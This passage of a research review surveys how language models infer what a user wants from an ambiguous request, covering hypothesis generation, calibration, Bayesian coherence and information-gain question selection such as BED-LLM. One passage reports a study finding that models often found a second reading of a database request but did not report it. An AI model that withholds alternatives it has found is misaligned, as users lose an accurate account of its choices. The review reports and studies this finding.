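*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar method, thought-tracing, for inferring what a character in a story believes and wants. It borrows from sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical technique that keeps several weighted guesses and updates them as evidence arrives. The model writes four hypotheses about the character's state of mind and extends each one as the story continues. It then rates how likely the character's latest action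 would be if each hypothesis were true, on a six-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program copies them and drops the others. If the hypotheses become too similar in wording, the model paraphrases them.

Thought-tracing raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 59.5% to 76.0% on ParaphrasedToMi, a set of questions that mostly concern who believes what. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, scored 73.0% at high effort. Much of the gain came from a different part of the method, in which the model first notes what the character could see. Removing that step lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 16 points, while giving all hypotheses equal weight lowered it by 4.

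The results for goals were worse. On questions about which object a person was searching for, thought-tracing alone lowered the accuracy of all four models, from 43% to 28% for Llama 3.3. Adding a chain of thought afterwards raised three of the four above their original accuracy. Kim and colleagues found a recurring error behind the drop. When a person kept seeing an object but went on searching elsewhere, the models often proposed that object as the goal, although the person probably didn't want it. An assistant could make the same mistake with a file that the user opened and then closed.

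### How complete the lists are

Measuring completeness requires knowing every valid hypothesis. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses scientific puzzles for which a program can list all the valid hypotheses, such as finding every network of causes that fits a set of experiments. It samples as many proposals from a model as there are valid hypotheses, then measures what share of the proposals are valid and what share of the valid hypotheses the model found.

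A model's proposals can be mostly valid and still miss most of the possible answers. In the hardest version of a puzzle about gene interactions, 68% of GPT-4o's proposals and 65% of GPT-5's were valid, but GPT-4o found only 14% of the possible answers, while GPT-5 found 48%. Reasoning models found a larger share of the answers than other models on all the harder puzzles, though they were also newer and stronger in other ways. Their lists became less complete as the number of possible answers grew. When there were 160 valid causal networks, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 proposed only valid ones, but they repeated themselves and so found only 58% to 72% of the networks.

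Drawing more samples is a slow remedy. If a model writes a given hypothesis with probability $p$ each time, the chance that it appears at least once in $N$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model writes the hypothesis, which may differ greatly from the chance that the user wants it. The user means Ortiz one time in five, but if the model mentions him in only 2% of samples, he will be missing from all twenty samples two times out of three. When Chen and colleagues tripled the number of samples in the gene puzzle, coverage rose by 2 points for one model and fell for two others. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, didn't help consistently either.

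The evidence on reasoning models is less favourable for ambiguous requests. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, prompted Qwen3 models to analyse a request for ambiguity and then list each interpretation with its answer. They compared "Thinking" versions, which are reasoning models, with "Instruct" versions, which wrote a shorter analysis. The table shows how often a list covered every valid answer to an ambiguous request.

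| Model | Questions about a passage | Database requests (Ambrosia) | Database requests (AmbiQT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Instruct | 45.5% | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| 4B Thinking | 31.7% | 3.1% | 12.2% |
| 235B Instruct | 45.5% | 18.3% | 38.2% |
| 235B Thinking | 50.4% | 12.2% | 38.1% |

The Thinking versions had no consistent advantage. On the passage questions, they often got stuck on one interpretation and wrote at length about it. The small models scored very low on database requests partly because they are weak at coding, since they also failed most of the unambiguous requests. Puzzles may suit long reasoning better because their rules define what counts as another valid answer, so a model can search systematically. A request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" has no such rule to make the model consider whether the budget applies to both genres.

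Saparina and Lapata also trained the 4B Instruct model with rewards for covering the valid answers, which raised its full coverage on Ambrosia to 74.1%. When a question about a passage was clear, the trained model still listed many unwanted extra answers.

Newer models leave out interpretations that they can compute. For *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) wrote 204 database requests that each left one calculation open. For example, suppose one film costs \$6 for two days and another costs \$6 for six. Their "average rental price per day" is \$2.00 if one averages the daily prices, but \$1.50 if one divides the average price by the average duration. The prompt asked for any other supported interpretation. On requests where a model could compute each interpretation when asked for it alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%,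 Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%.

Xu and colleagues say that in most of the misses, the model found the second reading but didn't report it. The answers alone don't show whether a model found that reading and left it out or never found it. Sampling again was a poor fix either way. On 55 of the requests, no model's five code samples covered both readings for more than 14, while a single response from Sonnet covered both for 34 when it had to state its assumptions.

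### Checking a list for gaps

If one reading dominates a list, every entry shares an assumption the user never stated, such as that Sam is Sam Lee. Even when the prompt asks for every reading with a different meaning, models typically return only the most straightforward ones, which *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) calls "default interpretations". Chen and colleagues found that seven models recovered none of the more complex answers in one gene puzzle. When they asked for answers at each level of complexity in turn, four of the models found some, but DeepSeek R1's overall coverage fell from 26% to 6%. In the Sam example, the equivalent is to ask the model separately for possible recipients and possible files.

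Near-duplicates are easier to catch, because they lead to the same action. *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* turns each interpretation into a database query, runs it and merges interpretations with identical results. Two hypotheses can likewise count as one if the assistant would send the same file to the same Sam under both. Leaving them separate can waste space and distort the decision about whether to ask. If nineteen entries are versions of sending something to Lee, one names Ortiz and all twenty have equal weight, Ortiz gets a probability of 0.05. That is too low for the question about the recipient to seem worth asking, so the assistant doesn't ask it, even though Ortiz is on the list. Paraphrasing such entries, as thought-tracing does, makes them look more varied without adding a new possibility.

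The assistant can't tell from the list alone that a goal is missing, and weighting the hypotheses, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' program does, can't restore it. Outside information such as the contact list can reveal the omission before the assistant acts. An answer that contradicts every hypothesis can also reveal it later, and a filter like the one in BED-LLM would then keep none of them. The user may also correct an assumption that the assistant didn't know it was making. If it asks "Should Sam Lee get the PDF or the slides?", the user can reply that they meant Ortiz. The calculated value of 1 for the format question doesn't include this benefit.

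## Putting probabilities on what the user might want

Having both Sams on the list doesn't settle whether to ask which one the user means. A wrong recipient wastes 50 minutes and a question takes 3, so if Lee is the likelier recipient and Ortiz has probability $p$, asking pays only if

$$50p > 3, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 0.06.$$

A model that says 0.05 when the right figure is 0.2 values the question at only 2.5, so it doesn't ask and forgoes a net benefit of 7. Other errors do less damage:

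| Right probability of Ortiz | Model's probability | Does it ask? | Minutes lost through the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | No | 7 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | No | 0 |

An error in estimating $p$ matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of 0.06, and here an unnecessary question wastes little time compared with failing to ask a necessary one. The break-even point falls as the stakes rise. If a misdirected file wasted 500 minutes, asking would be worthwhile whenever $p$ exceeded 0.006. An assistant therefore most needs accurate estimates of small probabilities when a mistake would be serious.

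### Three ways to read a model's belief

Researchers can ask a model to state its probabilities, sample it repeatedly and count how often it gives each answer, or read the probabilities it assigns to the next token. These methods can give different results because they measure different things.

A stated probability is text the model writes about its belief. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) treats stated probabilities as the practical choice for deployed models, which don't expose their token probabilities. But models tend to reuse a few high values. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models place their confidence in one of ten bands, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose one of the top two for more than 80% of its answers. The top band runs from 0.9 to 1.0. In the Sam example, asking is no longer worthwhile once Lee's probability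 passes 0.94, so choosing the top band, even correctly, doesn't determine whether the model should ask.

Counting samples avoids the model's habits in stating numbers, but it measures how often the model writes something, which may differ from the probability the model would assign if asked. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) have a model write clarified versions of a question, group those that mean the same thing, and use each group's share as its probability. For "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", a list that named the American, Canadian and Australian bills once each would make them equally probable, although most people asking probably mean the American one. The researchers therefore also tried having the model rate how likely each interpretation is.

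Small samples also give noisy estimates. If a model names Ortiz with probability 0.2, there is about a 7% chance that he appears at most once in twenty independent samples. The assistant would then estimate his probability at 0.05 or lower and not ask.

A program can read token probabilities without repeated sampling, but it has to add up the probabilities of all the phrases that mean the same thing, such as "Lee" and "Sam Lee". Even then, as *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) explains, the total may depend on how the prompt words the evidence, which a proper belief would not do. A chain of thought can also shift the probabilities. If it ends with "so I'll send it to Lee", the next mention of a recipient will almost certainly be Lee, even if the same reasoning gave Ortiz a one-in-five chance.

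*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these readings. A small model, Gemma 2 9B, was shown a simulated user's flight choices and then answered questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" A program used the resulting beliefs to recommend one of three new flights. Its recommendation matched the user's choice 48% of the time when the beliefs came from token probabilities and 41% when they came from stated distributions. The model's own recommendations matched only 37% of the time, barely better than chance. Across the three small open models the paper tested, a model's own recommendation matched the one implied by its token probabilities in only 21% to 46% of cases. A probability read from a model may therefore not be the one behind its choices.

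### Measuring calibration

The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by the model's confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers.

Suppose an assistant handles 100 requests like the one about Sam. In 60 of them it gives its preferred recipient a probability of 0.95, and it is right 48 times, or 80%. In the other 40 it gives a probability of 0.7 and is right 28 times, or 70%. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. This seemingly small error wastes a lot of time because the assistant never asks at 0.95. Its 12 wrong guesses there waste 600 minutes, while asking in all 60 cases would have taken 180.

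Probabilities can have zero calibration error and still not help an assistant decide when to ask. An assistant that says 0.8 every time and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it has to ask about every request. Another might say 1.0 for half the requests and always be right, and say 0.6 for the rest and be right 60% of the time. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it only has to ask about half the requests. The Brier score reflects this advantage. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The first assistant scores 0.16 and the second 0.12.

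### Whether longer reasoning improves calibration

Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning usually improves calibration. They compared six open reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on six sets of factual and exam questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, match in every column, so one set is probably a copying error. Leaving out either model gives 27 of 30.) On one set, TriviaQA, the calibration error was 0.084 for GLM-4 and 0.029 for its reasoning version, although their accuracy was almost the same.

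The content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit the chains of thought of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen, to remove the parts that explored alternatives or backtracked. The model's calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning. Removing the part where the model assessed its own confidence raised the error only to 0.063. Making models reason longer by adding "Wait," to the end of their reasoning didn't reliably help. These results suggest that an assistant working out which Sam the user means would do better to consider the second Sam than to assess its confidence in the first.

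Raising the effort of a model that already reasons has mixed effects. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at three levels of effort. Going from low to high effort on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and cut calibration error by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, accuracy hardly rose and calibration error grew. For questions the models got wrong at every level, calibration error is the average stated confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Having a fresh copy of the model look for flaws in the reasoning made o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 better calibrated, but made Claude more overconfident.

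*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports that even a little reasoning made a model's confidence estimates worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate science and about causes of cancer. On the climate statements, it overstated their confidence by 6 percentage points with no reasoning and by 21.3 points with a budget of 384 tokens. On the cancer statements, the overstatement rose from 15.6 to 35.6 points with 320 tokens. This conflicts with the finding of Yoon and colleagues, but their trivia questions had right or wrong answers, whereas this task required the model to reproduce the experts' own degree of doubt.

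Reasoning can also make a model look underconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured confidence by how a model's probability divides among answers with different meanings. Base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, were well calibrated when they answered immediately. When they reasoned through mathematics problems first, their most common answer was nearly always right, but they gave it much less than 100% of the time. Later training can also worsen calibration. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) cites several studies in which base models were better calibrated than versions tuned to follow instructions.

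Longer reasoning thus seems to help when it uncovers an alternative or corrects an answer, and to hurt when it only adds support for a conclusion the model has already reached. Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in current models.

### Whether beliefs move as they should

A model's probabilities can be calibrated, meaning they match outcomes, without being coherent. Coherent probabilities fit together, and in particular they change as Bayes' rule requires when an answer arrives. For example, a model could be right to give Ortiz a probability of 0.2 at first and then misjudge what the user's reply implies.

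One test of coherence uses the martingale property, which requires that the average of one's possible future beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, equal one's present belief. In the earlier example of asking about Monday's meeting, a "yes" (probability 0.4) should raise Ortiz's probability to 0.5 and a "no" should lower it to 0. The average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2, his starting probability. If a model's probability for Ortiz rose only to 0.3 after a "yes", the average would be 0.12, and its beliefs would be incoherent. The test can't catch every failure, since a model whose beliefs never changed in response to answers would pass it.

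Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the test to Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models data from simple, known processes and had them generate more data points. Generated points contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't change a model's predictions. The predictions stayed stable on average over short runs but drifted over longer ones in some settings. An assistant that imagines a user's replies before deciding what to ask could drift in the same way, even though imagined replies are not evidence about what the user wants.

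In a newer version of the test, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, examined the chain of thought itself. GPT-4o scored the belief expressed at each step of the reasoning from 0 to 1, and the researchers fitted the line

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon,$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the belief before a step and $\Delta b$ is the change. A coherent reasoner would have a slope $\beta_1$ of zero. A positive slope means that reasoning tends to push a belief further in the direction it already leaned. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 chain-of-thought setups, which covered six models, three kinds of question and three system prompts. It averaged 0.037 per step on forecasting questions and 0.103 on debates from an online forum. Prompts that encouraged critical thinking barely reduced it.

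On the forecasting questions, setups with steeper positive slopes also made worse predictions, which suggests that at least part of the drift was unjustified. A positive slope could be harmless if models open cautiously and then state the view they held all along. The risk for an assistant is that its probability for Lee might rise from 0.8 to 0.95 as it reasons, even though it has learned nothing about the user.

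Reasoning looks more useful when real evidence arrives. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, had people and models play a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then says which one is biased. To separate gathering evidence from interpreting it, the researchers calculated how often each player would have won by choosing the button most likely to be biased, given the evidence that player had collected. Inference loss is the gap between this rate and the player's actual success rate, and sampling loss is the gap between this rate and an optimal player's success rate.

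In the eight models that Guiomar and colleagues tested at both low and high effort, high effort cut the loss from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. At high effort, the models lost less than humans through poor inference (2.9 points against 5.8) but more through poor sampling (5.1 against 1.5). In one game played by gpt-oss-20b, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then button A. A statistical model fitted to gpt-oss-20b's choices showed it following the switch at high effort and sticking with C at low effort. Its internal activations showed the same pattern. The game scores only choices, so a model could pick the right button even if its probabilities were wrong.

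Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did score the probabilities, and used newer models. Each prompt listed past cases with up to five yes-or-no features, and the model had to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. In a separate prompt, it chose an action under stated costs. The researchers calculated the belief loss, which is the extra cost of acting on the model's probability instead of the correct one. (The 7 minutes lost by a model that puts Ortiz at 0.05 are a belief loss.)

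With at most one feature, GPT-5.5 at medium effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort had no loss. With five features, the Gemini and Claude models did have losses, mostly because their probability estimates were wrong. Some of this loss may come from reasonable assumptions, since the prompt didn't specify how the features related to the outcome. The loss also shrank when Sun and colleagues scored the answers by a different rule. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time, even when the prompt included the correct probability.

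### Learning a user's preferences

Qiu and colleagues test coherence on something closer to a user's goal, in experiments about choosing flights. A simulated user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, with 624 possible combinations. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. A program that starts with all 624 combinations equally likely and applies Bayes' rule recommends the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most of the language models hardly improved after the first round. Gemini 1.5 Pro ended at 51% and GPT-4.1 Mini at 42%, while human participants reached 47%. Gemma did no better when prompted for a chain of thought.

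Training made a large difference. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on conversations in which the assistant either always recommended the right flight or made the Bayesian program's best guess, which was often wrong in early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
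| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian guesses were probably better training examples because an assistant could work them out from what the user had shown so far. An assistant that is right in the first round must know something the conversation doesn't contain. Gemma trained only on flights, but its accuracy also rose from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on shopping for real products.

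*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal representations of these models. Gemma trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian program 84% of the time, against 69% for the version trained on right answers. Simple classifiers could also recover beliefs about the user from the models' middle layers, and these were closer to the correct beliefs in the Bayesian version. However, the Bayesian version's token probabilities favoured the chosen flight more strongly than the Bayesian program did, overstating how clear the choice was. The models recommended flights without writing any reasoning, which shows that a model can represent a usable belief about a user without stating it in a chain of thought.

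### Calibration about facts and about goals

Most calibration research concerns facts, and its results may not carry over to what a user wants. A model that is unsure of a fact may recall it or work it out by thinking longer, which justifies more confidence. But if the model is still unsure which Sam the user means after considering the contact list and past messages, more reasoning won't help, because only the user has the missing information. The closest parallel in the factual tests is therefore SimpleQA, where extra effort added confidence but little accuracy.

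Probabilities about goals are also harder to score than probabilities about trivia answers. Everyone who asks a trivia question should get the same answer, but two people who type "Send the report to Sam" may mean different Sams. To test whether 0.2 is the right probability that a user means Ortiz, researchers would need many comparable requests, with a record of what each user meant and what the assistant knew at the time.

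There is little direct evidence on whether models assign accurate probabilities to users' goals. Nahum and colleagues put probabilities on interpretations and test whether the resulting uncertainty separates ambiguous questions from clear ones, but not whether users mean an interpretation with a probability of 0.2 one time in five. Given one ambiguous and one clear question, their best method ranks the ambiguous one as more uncertain about 63% of the time, compared with 61% for methods that compare the model's answers and 50% for guessing. Poelitz and colleagues come closer with a puzzle game in which each instruction had one intended piece. When similar-looking pieces made mistakes more common, the models' stated uncertainty rose far too little. Choudhury and colleagues also found overconfidence in the hypotheses they sampled from a model.

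A model can do well by assuming common preferences, without learning about the individual. When Qiu and colleagues replaced their simulated users with 500 people, the untrained models did well after a single round, apparently because most people want things like cheaper flights. But they didn't improve as they saw more of a person's choices. Even the Bayesian program did much worse than with simulated users, because people often chose flights that contradicted their stated preferences. Some uncertainty about a user's goal may therefore remain even after the user has described it.

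In some systems, a wrong probability also affects which hypotheses the system keeps. After each turn, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' program has the model revise its list of interpretations based on its current belief, refining the likely ones and dropping the unlikely ones. If such a system put Ortiz at 0.05 when the right figure was 0.2, it might drop him from the list before any question could bring him up.

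## Scoring candidate questions in code and by written reasoning

An assistant that has a list of hypotheses and a probability for each can compare questions. The model may do this in its chain of thought, or a program around the model may do the arithmetic. Most experiments that compare the two methods use the game Twenty Questions, because it has one right answer and a good question is easy to define. If every remaining item is equally likely, the best yes-or-no question splits them in half.

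In *ChatGPT's Information Seeking Strategy*, Bertolazzi, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a small version of the game. The prompt listed eight items, and the model had to find the target with as few questions as possible. It took 7.24 questions on average. Naming the items one by one takes only about 4, and always halving the list takes 3.5, because two questions cut eight items to two and guessing between those takes one or two more.

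The model's first questions were nearly as informative as the ideal player's, but 39% of its second questions gained no information. It seemed to lose track of which items were left. Prompting the model to list the remaining items before each question lowered its average to 6.4, which closed about a fifth of the gap to the ideal player. The list is a short chain of thought, but it only helps the model update which items remain. The prompt did not require the model to compare candidate questions.

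### Simulating the conversation before asking

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, moved that comparison into a program. Before each question, their system does the following:

1. The model reads the conversation so far and the list of remaining possibilities, then proposes three yes-or-no questions.
2. For each question, the model sorts the possibilities into those that would give a "yes" and those that would give a "no".
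3. For each of the two answers, the model proposes three follow-up questions and sorts the possibilities again. This continues until the tree is three questions deep.
4. The program gives every question in the tree a reward based on its information gain.
5. The program passes the rewards up the tree and asks the first question with the highest total.

The program treats the possibilities as equally likely and assumes that each one fixes the answer. Under those assumptions, a question's information gain equals the entropy of its answer, so it depends only on $p$, the share of possibilities that would give a "yes". Hu and colleagues wanted larger differences between good and bad questions, so they penalised uneven splits further:

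$$R = \frac{-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)}{1+|2p-1|/0.4}.$$

Suppose eight animals remain. A question that splits them four and four gains 1 bit and has a reward of 1, while one that splits them six and two gains 0.81 bits but has a reward of only 0.36. The penalty made little difference in tests with GPT-3.5, where it raised success on three of five datasets, by less than 3 percentage points each time.

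To pass rewards up the tree, the program adds them along each path, weights the two answers by their probabilities and averages over the follow-up questions. Take a tree two questions deep, with a first question that splits the eight animals evenly. After a "yes", two of the three follow-ups split the remaining four animals evenly and the third splits them three and one, so their average reward is 0.79. After a "no", only one follow-up splits them evenly, and the average is 0.57. The first question's total is

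$$1 + 0.5\times 0.79 + 0.5\times 0.57 = 1.68.$$

A first question with a six–two split could reach at most 0.36 + 1 = 1.36, even if every follow-up were perfect.

Hu and colleagues found that averaging over the follow-ups worked as well as or better than using the best one, even though the player will later ask the best one rather than a random one. When they used the best follow-up instead, GPT-4's success fell on four of five datasets and stayed the same on the other, possibly because the model sometimes sorts the possibilities wrongly and picking the highest reward favours follow-ups that look good because of such errors. Looking one question ahead worked well, and success rose gradually as the tree grew to three levels, where the researchers stopped because of cost.

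The published version of *Uncertainty of Thoughts* reports that its method improved success by 38.1% on average over plain prompting, across five models and five datasets, including twenty questions, medical diagnosis and troubleshooting. This is an average of relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 30% counts as 50%. The average gain in percentage points was about 11. A workshop version from earlier in 2024 reports 57.8%. The two versions may have averaged over different models, since the published one leaves several older models to an appendix. Some of those models had very large gains, such as PaLM 2, whose success on one diagnosis dataset rose from 8% to 75%.

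The method helped more when the model was given the possibilities than when it had to list them itself. With a complete list of 111 common items, GPT-4's success rate rose from 50.5% to 71.2%. Without the list, it rose from 48.6% to 55.3%.

Hu and colleagues also ran a tree search in which GPT-4 rated the questions itself, given a hint to halve the possibilities. With the complete list of common items, this search found the target 42.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the full method. Replacing the model's ratings with the calculated reward improved the search by an average of 5.9%, so the scoring explains only part of the difference.

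### Why the entropy of the answer can mislead

Uncertainty of Thoughts removes every possibility that conflicts with an answer. This works if answers are always correct and conclusive, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that many are not. A patient without a fever may still have COVID-19. Even in their own tests, where GPT-4 played the user, about 6% of its answers were wrong in a sample of twenty-questions games that people checked. If these errors were independent, nearly half of ten-question games would contain at least one.

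The shortcut of scoring a question by the entropy of its answer also fails when answers are noisy. Some of that entropy would remain even if the assistant knew the target, as with the earlier question about thrash metal. Expected information gain subtracts this remaining entropy.

In the Sam example, where Lee has a probability of 0.8, asking which Sam gains 0.72 bits if the reply is always right. Now suppose that the reply is wrong one time in ten, whichever Sam the user means, perhaps because they answer in a hurry. The chance that they say "Lee" is

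$$0.8\times 0.9 + 0.2\times 0.1 = 0.74,$$

and the entropy of the reply rises to 0.83 bits. But 0.47 of those bits come from the errors and would remain even if the assistant knew which Sam the user meant. The question gains only 0.36 bits, half as much as before. (Its value in minutes also halves, from 10 to 5, which still justifies the 3 minutes it takes.)

The same problem is worse for the earlier question about whether Sam will be at Monday's meeting. Lee attends one Monday in four, so knowing that the user means Lee still leaves the answer uncertain.

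| Question | Entropy of the answer | Entropy left if the recipient were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which Sam? (always answered correctly) | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Which Sam? (wrong one time in ten) | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Will Sam be at Monday's meeting? | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

A program that scored these questions by the entropy of the answer would rank them in exactly the wrong order. It would even score unreliable replies about the recipient higher than reliable ones.

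### How BED-LLM chooses a question

BED-LLM, which Choudhury and colleagues released in August 2025, allows for noisy answers. In twenty questions, it first has the model list at least 15 varied hypotheses, with up to three attempts to reach that number. The program then checks the probability the model assigns to each earlier answer under each hypothesis, and drops the hypothesis if any of those probabilities is below 0.2. The remaining hypotheses get equal weight and carry over to the next turn unless a new answer rules them out.

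The model then sees the list and proposes 15 questions that would divide it roughly evenly. For every pairing of a question with a hypothesis, the program reads the probability of each answer from the model's token probabilities where it can. With $N$ hypotheses $h_1,\dots,h_N$, it estimates the information gain of a question $q$ as

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)\approx H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}p(a\mid h_n,q)\right)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H\bigl(p(a\mid h_n,q)\bigr),$$

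where $H$ is now the entropy of the answer. The first term averages the predictions and measures how uncertain the result is. The second term measures how uncertain each prediction is by itself, then averages. Both use the same predictions, so including the second term requires no further calls to the model. The program asks the question with the highest score, and if only one hypothesis is left, it makes a guess.

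Fifteen hypotheses can be enough, even though there are far more possible animals or celebrities, because the program only has to rank the questions. In one game, where the target was the actress Saoirse Ronan, five candidate questions ranked in the same order with ten hypotheses as with 85.

The program could also calculate information gain in the other direction. For each possible answer, it would prompt the model for what the target might then be and measure the model's uncertainty about the target. The two calculations would agree if the model's probabilities were coherent, but in practice they differ, and the second one lowered GPT-4o's success on animals from 93% to 70%. Choudhury and colleagues argue that a model's uncertainty is easier to measure over a few short answers than over every possible target. The second calculation is also slower, taking 41 hours instead of two and a half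 for the 100 animal games with Qwen2.5-72B.

BED-LLM also works better because it predicts each answer from the hypothesis alone, without showing the model the earlier conversation. When the researchers included the conversation, success fell in 13 of 15 comparisons. If the hypothesis is that the target is a penguin, the model can already predict whether the target can fly, and the earlier answers can only distract it.

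### What each part of BED-LLM contributes

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities and a mixed set of "things". A separate copy of the model knew the target and answered the questions. The table shows how often GPT-4o had identified the target by the end of the game, with standard errors of about 3 to 5 percentage points.

| How the player chooses a question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
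|---|---|---|---|
| The model asks directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The model writes a chain of thought, then asks | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| The model judges the candidate questions by reasoning | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| A program uses information gain on unfiltered hypotheses | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| A program uses the entropy of the answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| A program uses information gain (BED-LLM) | 93% | 86% | 64% |

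Across all their twenty-questions tests, Choudhury and colleagues report an average gain of 37.4 percentage points over plain prompting. The 38.1% reported for Uncertainty of Thoughts is a relative gain, equivalent to only about 11 points. The two results also come from different models and targets, so they don't show how the methods would compare in the same game.

The fourth row gives the results without the filter. The program still calculates information gain, but from the model's hypotheses, which are not checked against earlier answers. On animals and things, this did worse than letting the model choose its own questions. The plain player also had to guess from unfiltered beliefs, so worse questions probably explain the difference.

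A bad list can spoil the calculation. After earlier answers established that a person was male and known for civil rights or social justice, GPT-4o-mini's 15 hypotheses still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. With those two on the list, the question "Is this person a woman?" seems informative, although the earlier answers already settle it. Lists can also be too narrow. When the researchers sampled 200 hypotheses separately after two questions, most were the same few famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh.

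The fifth row keeps the filter but leaves out the second term of the formula, so the program treats every unpredictable answer as informative. For GPT-4o, this made little difference on animals but a large difference on celebrities and things. The full formula scored higher in all 18 combinations of model and target set, by 13 points on average. An older rule, which Kobalczyk and colleagues used in their animal game, assumes that each hypothesis gives one definite answer and picks the question that splits the hypotheses most evenly. It scored 83%, 63% and 40%.

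Noise matters even more in film recommendation, which is closer to what an assistant does. Choudhury and colleagues had models ask five multiple-choice questions about a simulated user's taste in films, then recommend ten films. The hypotheses were paragraphs describing possible tastes, and the simulator rated each recommendation from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations scored highest, though its lead was smaller than in twenty questions because plain prompting did fairly well. Choosing questions by the entropy of the answer was no better than plain prompting. People with the same general taste can answer a question about films differently, so an unpredictable answer is a poor sign that the question is useful.

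The advantage in twenty questions persisted when a different model gave the answers, and that test is a modest step towards testing on real users. The other methods partly caught up when Qwen2.5-72B could ask 50 questions instead of 20. Some of their failures at 20 questions were therefore due to slowness, but a user would lose patience long before the fiftieth question.

### Written reasoning against the calculated score

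The third and last rows of the table give the comparison most relevant to chain of thought. In both, the model proposes hypotheses, the program filters them, and the model writes candidate questions. They differ only in how the question is chosen. In the third row, the model is prompted to think through what might follow from each candidate and choose the most informative one. In the last row, the program chooses by calculating information gain.

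The calculation raised success with every model on every set of targets, by an average of 32 points. GPT-4o's success rose by 23 points on animals, 36 on celebrities and 22 on things. These gains show that the candidates included good questions, which the models often failed to pick out. Bertolazzi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had the opposite difficulty. They could judge accurately how informative a question was but had trouble coming up with the best one.

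The first two rows isolate the effect of writing a chain of thought before asking. For the second row, the prompt has the model write down what it has established and what information would help most. This raised GPT-4o's success by 15 to 18 points. The average gain across all six models was about 9 points, and Llama-3.3-70B hardly improved.

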